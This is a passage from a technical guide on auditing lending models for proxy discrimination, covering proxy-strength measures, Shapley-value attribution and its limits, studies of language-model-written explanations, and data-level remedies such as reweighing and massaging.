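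These are the results for "stable occupation" and for the employer rating from the earlier lending example:

| | Stable occupation | Employer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with group | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| R-squared | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Mutual information | 0.05 bits | 0.28 bits |
| AUC for predicting group | 0.625 | 0.80 |

"Stable occupation" alone produces the lender's 25-point approval gap, even though it seems like a weak proxy. Someone who used it to guess each applicant's group would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. When a yes/no feature makes the decision, the approval gap is 2 × AUC − 1, so the AUC of 0.625 here gives a gap of 0.25. An auditor who dismisses every AUC below 0.65 would accept approval gaps of up to 30 points.

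The low R-squared still has one advantage. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They artificially raised men's scores by an average of b points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores. If changing an application's names, pronouns and similar cues from female to male raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man by d, the altered scores add 2b · d to the difference in predictions between the two versions.

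In their data, d was 0.91, so the models reproduced about 91% of the added bias. The inputs were lists of numbers computed from the application texts, without the gender column, and they predicted gender with an AUC of 0.996. For a single yes/no feature, the average difference between the groups in this estimated probability equals R-squared. A model that used only "stable occupation" would therefore pass on about 7% of a penalty applied equally to everyone in group B in the records. The approval gap is much larger because it doesn't depend on faulty records.

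For texts, the auditor has to train a model to predict the group and test it on people who weren't in its training data. Searching for stereotyped words isn't enough. Leininger and colleagues found no consistent gender pattern when they compared their generated résumés with established lists of "agentic" and "communal" words, but a trained model could recover the gender of the deleted names. The test should also use exactly the numbers the downstream model receives. In an experiment with patient records, *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) made one of a language model's internal representations less revealing of gender, but another still revealed it almost perfectly.

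### What the feature adds to the other columns

Next, the auditor predicts the group from the existing columns, adds the new feature, and calculates the *change in R-squared*:

R²(existing columns + new feature) − R²(existing columns).

If the lender already uses the employer rating and the two features are unrelated within each group, adding "stable occupation" raises R-squared from 0.36 to 0.39. The increase is 0.03 rather than 0.07 because the two features provide some of the same information about group membership.

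If adding a feature barely improves predictions of the group, that may only mean the other columns had already revealed it. In the German credit dataset, the other columns predict whether someone is over 25 with an AUC of 0.79, according to Ceccon and colleagues. In a Taiwanese dataset on credit defaults, *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* reconstructed gender with an AUC of 0.65.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) recommends predicting the protected group with the same type of model that makes the decisions. A linear model would miss combinations such as the exclusive-or of two harmless-looking columns, which a more flexible decision model might use.

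### Retraining without the feature

None of these measures shows what the feature does to people. To find out, the auditor retrains the downstream model without it. For the lender, it is worth adding a version in which home care workers have a "yes":

| Version of "stable occupation" | Correct decisions | Approval gap | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (approve everyone) | 75.0% | 0 points | 0 |
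| As the language model wrote it | 78.5% | 25 points | 0.20 |
| With home care workers corrected | 81.3% | 17 points | 0.10 |

The third row is better than the second on every measure. An auditor who only removes features would see just the first two rows, which suggest that the lender must choose between accuracy and equal approval rates.

The accuracy lost by removing the feature also depends on how many loans the lender makes. If the lender had money for only 675 loans and no other way to choose borrowers, it would have to pick them at random, and about 59% of its decisions would be correct. A comparison should state whether it holds the number of approvals fixed.

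Most of the people interviewed by Black and colleagues reduced disparities mainly by removing one feature at a time, known as *drop-one* analysis. One engineer called it an "old school method" that no longer works, and many others agreed that complex models need something better. If two features carry the same information, removing either one changes little, because the model uses the other instead. Some lenders train thousands of alternative models and choose the fairest among those that lose no more than 1% or 2% in performance, while others accept no loss.

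Some of the gap can also come from features that nobody considers proxies. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), correcting every decision the audit flagged on the Adult dataset raised the ratio between the sexes' rates of favourable decisions from 0.078 to 0.449. This was still far below 0.80. Education and working hours, which the audit used as measures of merit, correlated with sex and race.

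### The proxy-capacity framework

Averages can hide a single revealing value. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposed a test for this. It calculates a group's share among the people with each value of a feature, or within each range of values for a numerical feature. The feature fails if the largest of these shares reaches a threshold T:

max P(member of the group | value or range) ≥ T.

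A fixed threshold would treat groups of different sizes differently. A value shared by 95% women is less remarkable in a population that is 80% women than in one that is 3% women. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence, B, which is how many times more common the value must be among members of the group than among everyone else. If π is the group's share of all applicants, the threshold is

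T = B · π / (1 − π + B · π).

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%.

In a simulation, Sharma created a feature that revealed group membership only in a narrow middle range of its values. In that range, 78% of people belonged to the group, compared with 20% overall. Yet the feature's AUC was 0.52 and its correlation with group membership was 0.02, so an auditor using either measure would have missed the connection. On the Adult dataset, the test flagged the occupation "private household service" because 94% of the 242 people in it were women. As a yes/no feature, this occupation had an AUC of only 0.50 for predicting sex, because so few people work in it.

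The test is less helpful for the invented lender, because it would flag the original job title column but accept the generated feature that turns the job title into an unjustified "no". Group B makes up 69% of applicants with a "no" for "stable occupation", and a "no" is 2.25 times as common in group B as in group A. The feature passes even with B = 3. The job title "home care worker" fails with B = 19, because all 40 people who hold it are in group B.

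When the protected attribute is estimated, group shares look less extreme than they are, so a proxy can pass the test. For example, if the estimate averages 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else, a feature value whose holders are 95% members appears to have a share of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Sharma therefore lowers the threshold by the same calculation. This correction fails if the feature overlaps with the data used to make the estimate, as when an auditor tests postcodes using BISG, which estimates race partly from location.

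### Making a feature reveal less

Instead of deleting a feature that fails, Sharma adjusts it. A second model, g, calculates a correction for each person from their other features:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features).

During training, g tries to reduce the largest group share while keeping the corrections small. Training requires the protected attribute, but later use doesn't.

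In simulations, every feature that had failed the test passed it after the adjustment. When the feature was useful for prediction, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of its contribution to AUC. On census data from California, the test flagged education because people who chose "some other race" made up 29% of those without a high-school diploma but 12% of everyone. One version of the adjustment reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of education's contribution to AUC. That contribution was only 0.01. Education failed only because Sharma used B = 3 here, which set the threshold at 28%, whereas B = 19 would have set it at 72%.

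Sharma acknowledges that the threshold is a matter of judgement, and that features which pass individually can together still reveal the group. The second caveat is serious because it applies to every adjusted feature. The downstream model also receives the other features, and anyone who has them can calculate g, subtract it and recover the original value. The complete set of columns therefore reveals exactly as much about the group as before. This may be part of why the adjustment reduces accuracy so little.

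The published results don't include the gap in decisions, so a lender would have to measure that itself and explain why two applicants with the same education have different values for the feature. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.

### Separate scores for accuracy and discrimination

A feature can be both useful and discriminatory, so it makes sense to score the two properties separately. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, developed an early method for this. With X for the feature, Y for the outcome and G for the group, the accuracy score is

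I(Y; X | G, other features),

which is the information the feature provides about the outcome to someone who already knows the group and all the other features. If the lender has no other features, the score is 0.16 bits for "stable occupation" and 0 for the employer rating, which predicts repayment only by marking the group.

The discrimination score multiplies three quantities:

SI(Y; X, G) × I(X; G) × I(X; G | Y).

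The discrimination score combines three quantities and is 0 if any of them is 0. The first, SI, is the information about the outcome that the feature and the group share. The second is how much the feature reveals about the group, and the third is how much it reveals about the group among people with the same outcome. Khodadadian and colleagues use Shapley values to average the accuracy and discrimination scores over different combinations of features. They then calculate an overall score of accuracy − α × discrimination, where α sets the weight of discrimination.

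They tested this on Compas, with race as the protected attribute:

| Feature | Accuracy score | Discrimination score (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.036 | 5.0 |
| Length of stay in jail | 0.018 | 2.3 |
| Age | 0.018 | 6.1 |

Khodadadian and colleagues then retrained a classifier without each feature in turn. Removing age or prior offences left the least bias, as expected from the scores. Length of stay is clearly preferable to age, since it is about equally useful and less than half as discriminatory. Prior offences have a higher overall score than length of stay if α is below about 6,500, but the method does not determine the right value of α. The scores also measure accuracy against the recorded outcome, a new arrest within two years, so label bias can make a feature look more accurate than it is.

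### Testing hundreds of proposed features

One of the text-based systems described earlier proposes about 90 features a round, so it passes 300 in its fourth round. If 300 features had no connection to group membership, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about 15. Testing several protected attributes and many ranges of each feature multiplies the false alarms, a problem Weerts and colleagues also warn about.

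The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, but this makes real proxies easier to miss. With 500 applicants in each group, and a feature that is "yes" for about half of them, a single test at the 5% level detects a gap of roughly 6 points. Dividing that level by 300 raises the detectable gap to about 12 points, so the test would probably miss a feature with a real gap of 10 points. Either threshold would flag "Stable occupation", which has a gap of 25 points. It is usually better to screen features with the first test, then check the flagged ones on applicants whose data wasn't used in the screening.

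Features that pass also need a second check, because a system that keeps generating features until some pass will select those that passed by luck. Repeated testing can also expose demographic information. One lender in the study by Black and colleagues limits how often its developers can query an automatic bias estimator, because 150 queries could let them work out demographic information they aren't supposed to have. An agent that tests its features automatically could make that many queries within minutes, so the limit should apply to it too.

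### Why the strength of a proxy doesn't settle the matter

Weerts and colleagues distinguish *proxy capacity*, how well a feature can reveal a protected attribute, from *proxy use*, whether the model relies on the feature in a way that disadvantages people. For example, a photograph of a face reveals skin colour, but a model that processes the photograph doesn't necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage. An auditor can test for proxy use by changing one person's value for the feature, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the decision changes. In a lending audit, the auditor might change a home care worker's value from "no" to "yes" and find that the lender then approves the loan.

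Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, extended this test to combinations of features. For a woman who was refused a loan, their method searches for small changes to her data that would get her approved. A separate model then predicts the sex of the altered applicant. The researchers treat it as a warning sign if women's altered profiles are classified as male more often than men's are classified as female. This is not proof of bias, because if approval requires a higher income and men in the data earn more, raising a woman's income will make her profile look more like a man's even if the lender judges income fairly.

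Using a proxy can also be reasonable. Sharma notes that lenders generally consider credit scores acceptable, even though average scores differ between demographic groups. Sharma also cites a definition from Federal Reserve economists, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its correlation with group membership. The employer rating is a proxy by this definition, but "stable occupation" is not, because it predicts repayment within each group.

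This definition correctly focuses on a feature's predictive power, but it is too lenient. Any feature with some predictive power within groups falls outside it, even if most of the feature's effect comes from identifying the group. The definition also applies to the column as a whole, so it doesn't detect the mistake about home care workers.

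## What attribution checks can and cannot show

Changing one applicant's value for a feature shows whether that feature affects the decision, but a model with dozens of inputs has too many combinations to try by hand. Many auditors therefore use *feature attribution*, a method that divides a model's output among its input features. The most common software for this is SHAP, which is based on the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

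### How Shapley values divide a score

The features are the team members, and the model's output is what they earn. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the average output when feature i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders of adding features.

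Suppose the invented lender approves everyone who has a "stable occupation" or savings. The first applies to 67.5% of applicants and the second to 40%, and the two are unrelated, so the lender approves 80.5% of applicants. It refuses an applicant who has neither, and the Shapley values divide that result as follows:

| Order | Contribution of occupation | Contribution of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation first | 0.400 − 0.805 = −0.405 | 0 − 0.400 = −0.400 |
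| Savings first | 0 − 0.675 = −0.675 | 0.675 − 0.805 = −0.130 |
| Average | −0.540 | −0.265 |

The two averages add up to −0.805, which is the difference between this applicant's result (0) and the average result (0.805). Shapley values always add up in this way.

In the usual fairness check, the auditor computes attribution values for a sample of applicants, ranks the features by the average size of their values, and looks for protected attributes or suspicious features near the top.

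The result depends on how the software fills in features that aren't in S. For *interventional* values, it uses data from randomly chosen applicants, while for *conditional* values, it uses only applicants who match the person on the features in S. A feature that the model ignores always has an interventional value of zero, but it can have a large conditional value if it correlates with a feature the model uses. The auditor therefore needs to know which version the software computes.

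### What the check catches

If a feature's interventional value isn't zero, the model uses the feature. The check therefore catches a protected column that someone left in the table, and it can reveal reliance on something meaningless, such as a loan's ID number. It can also show that a feature affects the score in an unexpected direction, for example if more years in a job lower an applicant's score.

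In one special case the check is exact. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, considered a linear model with features that are statistically independent of each other. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φ_i = β_i × (x_i − average of x_i),

where β_i is the feature's weight and x_i the person's value. If a protected attribute is one of the features, its Shapley value is zero for everyone exactly when the model's output is unrelated to that attribute. Loan tables rarely meet the second condition, because income, occupation, postcode and age are all related to each other.

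### A zero for the protected attribute

When features are related, a protected attribute can have a value of zero even though the groups get different results. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the protected attribute is the square of the feature that the model uses. The feature x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, so the protected attribute is either 4 or 1:

| Feature x | Protected attribute (x²) | Approved if x is at least 2 |
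|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | No |
| −1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 4 | Yes |

If the model's score increases linearly with x, the protected attribute has a Shapley value of zero for everyone, in both versions. The average score is the same in both groups, but scores are more spread out in the group with x² = 4. If the lender sets a cut-off and approves everyone with an x of at least 2, it approves half of that group and nobody in the other.

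The interventional value for the protected attribute is still zero after the cut-off, because the model doesn't use that column. The conditional value is no longer zero, because knowing that someone's attribute is 4 raises their estimated chance of approval from 25% to 50%. Conditional values can therefore reveal a proxy that interventional values miss, but they don't show which columns the model uses.

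Most lenders have removed the protected attribute from their models, so an attribution report gives no score for it, not even a zero that they could misread. The invented lender's report has no line for group membership because the model doesn't use it as an input, yet approval rates still differ by 25 points between groups.

### Ten copies of one feature

Shapley values split credit for a result among features that carry the same information. When the lender approves everyone with a "stable occupation" and nobody else, that feature has an average Shapley value of +0.125 in group A and −0.125 in group B. The difference equals the whole 25-point approval gap. If the lender replaces the feature with ten identical copies, and the model gives them equal weight, each copy accounts for only 2.5 points. The decisions don't change, but an auditor who reviews only features that contribute more than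 5 points would review none of the copies.

If the model used only the first copy, that copy would have an interventional value of 25 points and the other nine would have zero. Conditional values would still be split evenly among all ten. Two models that make identical decisions can therefore have very different attribution reports.

Exact copies are simple to find and delete, but a language model that proposes dozens of features per round can easily produce near-copies with different names, such as "secure job", "low-turnover sector" and "long-term role". Retraining without one of them wouldn't expose the problem either. It is better to group all features derived from the same column and calculate one value for the group. For the lender, that would put the 25 points back on a single line, "features derived from job title".

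### Errors made before the downstream model

Attribution values describe how the downstream model uses "stable occupation", which it receives as a finished column. They can't show whether the language model sorted the jobs by how long people keep them or by a stereotype. If "stable occupation" is the only input, everyone with a "no" gets the same value of −0.675, including all 40 home care workers and the people whose jobs really are insecure.

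The same is true when a feature is less accurate for one group. In the earlier example of applicants' letters, the language model found a steady income in 525 letters and missed it in 75, mostly from group B. If the lender approved only those 525 applicants, each of the 75 whose income was missed would have a Shapley value of −0.525 for "steady income". That value would correctly explain the decision, even though these applicants do have a steady income.

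### When attributions are no better than guessing

People often read attributions as answers to "what if" questions, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

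- A method is *complete* if the values for a person add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would have if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for neural networks.

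There are also conditions on the data and the model. The feature must take many values, and some of the people used for comparison must have values outside the range being asked about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in any given way near the person in question and to vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now suppose an auditor wants to use the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near one person, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Under these conditions, any such test satisfies

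specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test's specificity is its lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same measure for models with the second. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both. If a test is right at least 90% of the time for every model with the first behaviour, it is right at most 10% of the time for some models with the second.

Suppose a neural network scores people by income alone, and an applicant who earns £30,000 gets a score of 0.6, while the average over all applicants is 0.5. A complete attribution method must give income a value of 0.1, the difference between the two. Two networks with the same average may both give this applicant 0.6, even if the score rises with income around £30,000 in one and falls in the other. The value for income is 0.1 in both, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

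The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be informative about a particular model. It doesn't apply if the auditor knows that the model is linear. Many generated features have only two values, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, though it does cover a fit score from 1 to 100. Decision trees also fall outside its exact conditions because they produce steps rather than sloping lines. But the income example still works with one tree whose output steps up near £30,000 and another whose output steps down there.

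The problem also occurs outside contrived models. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that measure the effect of small changes to an input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

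Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly with changed inputs. This can take many runs when features have many possible values. In one of their examples, with ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% reliability whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. A yes/no feature requires far fewer. With 1,000 extra runs, the lender can switch "stable occupation" for each of its 1,000 applicants and see exactly whose decision changes.

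*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues more broadly that no method that explains a finished model from the outside can certify that the model reasons fairly, unless the auditor also makes assumptions about causes. People can also manipulate attributions to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute, so an auditor shouldn't accept a developer's attribution report as proof of fairness.

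### Attributing the gap itself

Instead of explaining individual scores and then looking for signs of unfairness, an auditor can use Shapley values to divide up the gap between groups. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, do this by replacing the model's output f(x) with

g(x) = f(x) / (share of A) for members of group A,
g(x) = −f(x) / (share of B) for members of group B.

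The average of g over everyone is the average output in group A minus the average output in group B. If the output is a yes/no decision, this is the demographic parity difference. At the lender, each group makes up half the applicants, so the average is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The Shapley values of g, averaged over everyone, add up to the same number. Each feature's share of the gap is its average ordinary Shapley value in group A minus its average in group B.

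Begley and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained an ordinary model, then retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex. The share of the gap attributed to sex fell to zero, which would have satisfied the usual check. But the shares for marital status and relationship rose, and the total gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The two models predicted the same outcome for more than 98% of the people in the test data. A developer can shift attribution from sex to marital status, but the total falls only if the gap itself narrows.

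An auditor can calculate the total without any attribution, so the method's contribution is the division among features, and that division has the weaknesses described above. Ten copies of "stable occupation" would still account for 2.5 points each. The method also can't show whether a feature's share of the gap is justified. Suppose the lender's score gives half its weight to "stable occupation" and half to the employer rating from the earlier lending example. The average score is 0.80 in group A and 0.375 in group B:

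| Feature | Weight | Gap in the feature | Share of the gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable occupation | 0.5 | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| Employer rating | 0.5 | 60 points | 30 points |
| Total | | | 42.5 points |

The table correctly shows that the employer rating is the larger source of the gap, but it doesn't show that only "stable occupation" predicts repayment within each group.

Begley and colleagues also suggest dividing the model's accuracy among its features and comparing each feature's contribution to accuracy with its contribution to the gap. In their ordinary model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature, but it also contributed heavily to the gap. The comparison can help when a feature adds much to the gap and little to accuracy. But the employer rating would also contribute to accuracy, because marking group membership improves prediction,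 so the auditor still has to compare applicants within each group.

### Comparing explanations between groups

A total gap of zero can hide large contributions that cancel out. After Begley and colleagues corrected their model to reduce its gap, the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and other features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the overall results look fair. Mougan and colleagues developed a test for this. Their definition of *equal treatment* requires people's complete lists of Shapley values to have the same distribution in every group.

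To run the test, the auditor splits the data into three parts and trains the model on the first, unless the model already exists. The auditor then calculates the Shapley values for the people in the second part and trains another model, the *inspector*, to predict each person's group from those values alone. Finally, the auditor measures the inspector's AUC on the third part. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, the features affect the groups' scores in different ways, and the inspector's weights suggest which features are responsible.

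Since a person's score is the sum of their Shapley values and a constant, equal treatment in this sense guarantees that the scores have the same distribution in each group. Equal score distributions don't guarantee equal treatment, however. If the lender's score gave group A a 12.5-point advantage through occupation and group B an equal advantage through savings, the average scores would be equal, but the inspector could still tell the groups apart.

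The test is also better than a test of the inputs alone at showing whether the model uses a proxy that the table contains. In one simulation, the data contained a feature that was related to group membership but had no bearing on the outcome. An inspector given the raw inputs raised a false alarm, but one given the Shapley values did not. On American census data, with income as the outcome and race as the protected attribute, the test found differences that a comparison of scores missed. Education was a major source of these differences, and weekly working hours were less important.

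The test doesn't need recorded outcomes, so *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes it for monitoring models after deployment. A lender could run it on this month's applicants, years before it learns who repays.

But the name "equal treatment" is misleading. If a lender applies the same formula to everyone, the formula includes income, and one group earns more, that group's Shapley values for income will be higher and the model will fail the test. Failing the test therefore doesn't show whether the lender judges the groups by different standards or applies one standard to groups with different incomes. For a model with only one yes/no feature, the inspector adds nothing to the earlier proxy tests. With "stable occupation", the inspector's AUC would be 0.625, the same as in those tests.

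*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* partly answers this objection with a stricter comparison. It compares explanations only between people with the same values for all features relevant to the task. But someone has to decide which features are relevant. If the lender counts "stable occupation" as relevant, its model passes automatically, despite the mistake about home care workers.

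A model can also pass the original test when it shouldn't. Suppose 320 letters from group A and 380 from group B describe a steady income, and the language model recognises 95% of these in A and 80% in B. It answers "yes" for 304 people in each group. If this is the downstream model's only feature, the Shapley values have the same distribution in both groups, so the test detects no difference between them. Yet the language model has missed 76 people in B and only 16 in A.

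The choice of inspector also matters. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression, which would fail to detect the squared attribute. The Shapley values for x rise linearly with x, and the group with x² = 4 has both the highest and the lowest values, so a logistic regression can do no better than an AUC of 0.5. A decision tree could separate the groups perfectly. An auditor who finds no difference with one type of inspector should therefore try another.

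### Treating groups as team members

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies Shapley values in two stages. The first stage divides a measure of the model's performance, such as the true-positive rate, between the groups. The second divides each group's value among the features. A feature's contribution to the gap is the difference between its values for the two groups. The framework also tests each contribution for statistical significance, which Begley and colleagues' method does not do.

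With two groups, the first stage only restates the gap. The difference between the groups' values is the ordinary difference in their true-positive rates, divided by a constant. The second stage is more informative. The researchers tested the framework on the Adult dataset with a model that used four features to predict high earnings. Its true-positive rate was about 24 points higher for men than for women. They divided the gap among the features using Shapley values and four other sharing rules. One of these, the *equal surplus* rule, gives each feature what it contributes on its own and then divides the remainder equally. In percentage points of the true-positive rate, with positive numbers widening the gap, two of the rules gave these results:

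| Feature | Shapley value | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.5 | 40.9 |
| Weekly hours | 14.0 | 10.9 |
| Education | 3.4 | −7.6 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −20.1 |
| Total | 24.1 | 24.1 |

Age and working hours widened the gap under all five rules. Education widened it under some rules and narrowed it under others, though its contribution wasn't statistically significant under either rule in the table. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues settle such disagreements by majority vote, but the rules aren't independent, since one of the five is the average of the two in the table.

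Marital status narrowed the gap here but widened the gap in Begley and colleagues' analysis of the same dataset. The two results are compatible because one concerns true-positive rates and the other all favourable predictions, and the models had different features. An auditor who calls marital status a source of unfairness in this dataset therefore needs to name the measure, the model and the sharing rule.

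The significance tests treat the trained model as fixed, so they show how much the contributions could vary with a different test sample but not after retraining. This is a limitation when features overlap, because retraining can shift attribution from one feature to another while hardly changing the decisions. Label bias would distort the whole analysis, because the true-positive rate depends on recorded outcomes.

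### The language model's own reasons

A language model can also explain a feature or a decision in words, as in CAAFE's "Usefulness" comments. These explanations are easier to read than Shapley values, and they might reveal why the model built a feature, which attribution can't. No study covered here tested the reasons models give for generated features, but two compared SHAP with models' explanations of predictions.

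*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used three small open models to estimate the probability that Lending Club borrowers would repay. The researchers also asked the models whether each feature, such as the debt-to-income ratio, affects an application positively, negatively or not at all, and compared the answers with SHAP values from 250 loans.

According to the paper's abstract, the models' explanations often fail to match SHAP, but the detailed comparison covers only two features and mostly finds agreement. The clear exception was Gemma 2 9B, which rated a higher debt ratio as negative, although its SHAP values were positive for borrowers with high ratios. The prompt about each feature didn't describe any borrower, so the answers may reflect general beliefs about credit rather than how the model scored these borrowers.

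SHAP is also an imperfect standard here. The data contain both a loan grade, such as B, and a sub-grade, such as B3, which already includes the grade. LightGBM, a conventional model in the study, relied mainly on the sub-grade, with an importance of 0.062 compared with 0.013 for the grade. Gemma relied more on the grade (0.079) than on the sub-grade (0.046). Part of this difference may reflect how SHAP divided importance between two overlapping features, rather than how the models reasoned.

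In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether language models can turn SHAP values into accurate explanations for people who were turned down. They trained conventional models without protected attributes on four datasets about credit, employment and education. For 100 unfavourable predictions per dataset, five language models wrote an explanation from the person's data and the three most important features with their SHAP values. The prompt included the person's true protected attributes, left them out, or replaced one with a false value.

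The models sometimes misstated the direction of a feature's effect, even with the correct SHAP values in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction correctly in 98.6% of cases, but GPT-4o-mini in only 71.2%. Most errors presented something that had counted in a person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, for instance, having no checking account counted in some applicants' favour, and GPT-4o-mini never described this correctly.

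These errors affected some groups more than others. In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were more likely than men to have one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men.

Hiding the protected attributes didn't solve this problem. GPT-4o-mini stated women's feature values correctly 96% of the time when the prompt included the protected attributes and 84% of the time when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had no significant differences of this kind, so using a better model helped more than hiding the attributes.

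Better models had other problems when the prompt did include the protected attributes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections, its explanations for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants included a statement that race or gender had played no role. The explanations had a word limit, and those with this statement covered fewer of the applicant's other features. In a dataset of school students, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls, and it also wrote less positively about girls when they were relabelled as boys. Leaving out the protected attributes mostly removed these differences.

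Each dataset contributed only 100 cases, so some differences probably went undetected. The study also doesn't show how often such errors occur with the newest models. But a lender that has to give refused applicants specific reasons shouldn't let a language model write them unchecked. Software can compare the stated direction of each effect with the SHAP values, once the statements are in a structured form. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract them, and 94 of 100 extractions checked by hand were fully correct.

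A comment about a generated feature is harder to check, because SHAP values don't show why the language model built the feature. The lender can still test the comment's claim. For example, if the comment is that people in stable jobs are more likely to repay, the lender can calculate the repayment rate for each job title that the model marked "no" and that has enough borrowers. Home care workers repay more often than the average applicant, so the comment doesn't support marking them "no".

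## Correcting the data, the model or its decisions

The lender now knows that the "stable occupation" entry for home care workers is wrong, and it can change it to "yes". But an auditor can't always trace a gap to a faulty entry, and here a gap remains even after the correction. The lender can also drop the feature, change the training data, constrain the training or adjust the decisions afterwards. Most of these methods are older than today's language models, and researchers have tested nearly all of them only on ordinary tables.

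### Dropping or altering the feature

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) call the simplest remedy *suppression*. The lender deletes the protected attribute and the columns that correlate most strongly with it. Kamiran and Calders use it as a baseline for judging better methods.

Suppose the lender's table contains both "stable occupation" and the employer rating from the earlier lending example. Under suppression, the lender would delete the employer rating first, because it correlates more strongly with group membership. This wouldn't reduce accuracy, since the rating doesn't predict repayment within either group. If the lender also deleted "stable occupation", it would go back to approving everyone. The correlations give a sensible order for deleting columns, but the lender can't use them to decide when to stop.

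If the lender knows what is wrong with a feature, fixing it is better than dropping it, as the corrected list of job titles showed.

### Reweighing the training data

*Reweighing* keeps every column and record but gives some people more influence on the training than others. In the notation of Holistic AI, whose software includes the method, each person's weight is

weight = P_exp(group and outcome) / P_obs(group and outcome).

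P_obs is the share of people in the data who have this combination of group and outcome. P_exp is what that share would be if group and outcome were unrelated, which is the group's share times the outcome's share. For defaulters in group A, P_exp is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and P_obs is 0.10, so the weight is 1.25. These are the weights for all the applicants:

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
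| A, repaid | 400 | 0.94 | 375 |
| A, defaulted | 100 | 1.25 | 125 |
| B, repaid | 350 | 1.07 | 375 |
| B, defaulted | 150 | 0.83 | 125 |

In the weighted data, 75% of each group repays. When a model is trained on "stable occupation" with these weights, its predicted repayment rate moves only from 89.6% to 88.9% for a "yes" and from 44.6% to 46.2% for a "no". The lender therefore still approves everyone with a "yes" and nobody else, and the gap is still 25 points. Reweighing removes the link between group and outcome, but "stable occupation" gets almost none of its predictive power from that link.

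The employer rating predicts repayment only through its link to group membership. In the weighted data, 75% of people repay whether their employer has a high or a low rating, so the rating no longer helps the model predict repayment. A column that only marks group membership also loses its predictive power, and its AUC drops from 0.57 to 0.5. A lender could therefore apply the weights earlier, when the acceptance rule tests each proposed feature. Features that predict repayment only by marking the group would then pass only by chance. This suggestion has not been tested.

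Kamiran and Calders also describe *massaging*, which changes some of the recorded outcomes. To equalise the repayment rates, the lender would choose borderline cases, relabelling 25 defaulters in group B with a "yes" as repayers and 25 repayers in group A with a "no" as defaulters. This makes the feature look more accurate than it is. The predicted repayment rate rises to 93.3% for a "yes" and falls to 36.9% for a "no", but the decisions again stay the same.

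In Kamiran and Calders' experiments, massaging clearly reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy. Their models used many columns and could rely less on some and more on others. A model with one feature can't do that, so the lender's example is a hard case for any method that changes only the training data.

### Constraining the training

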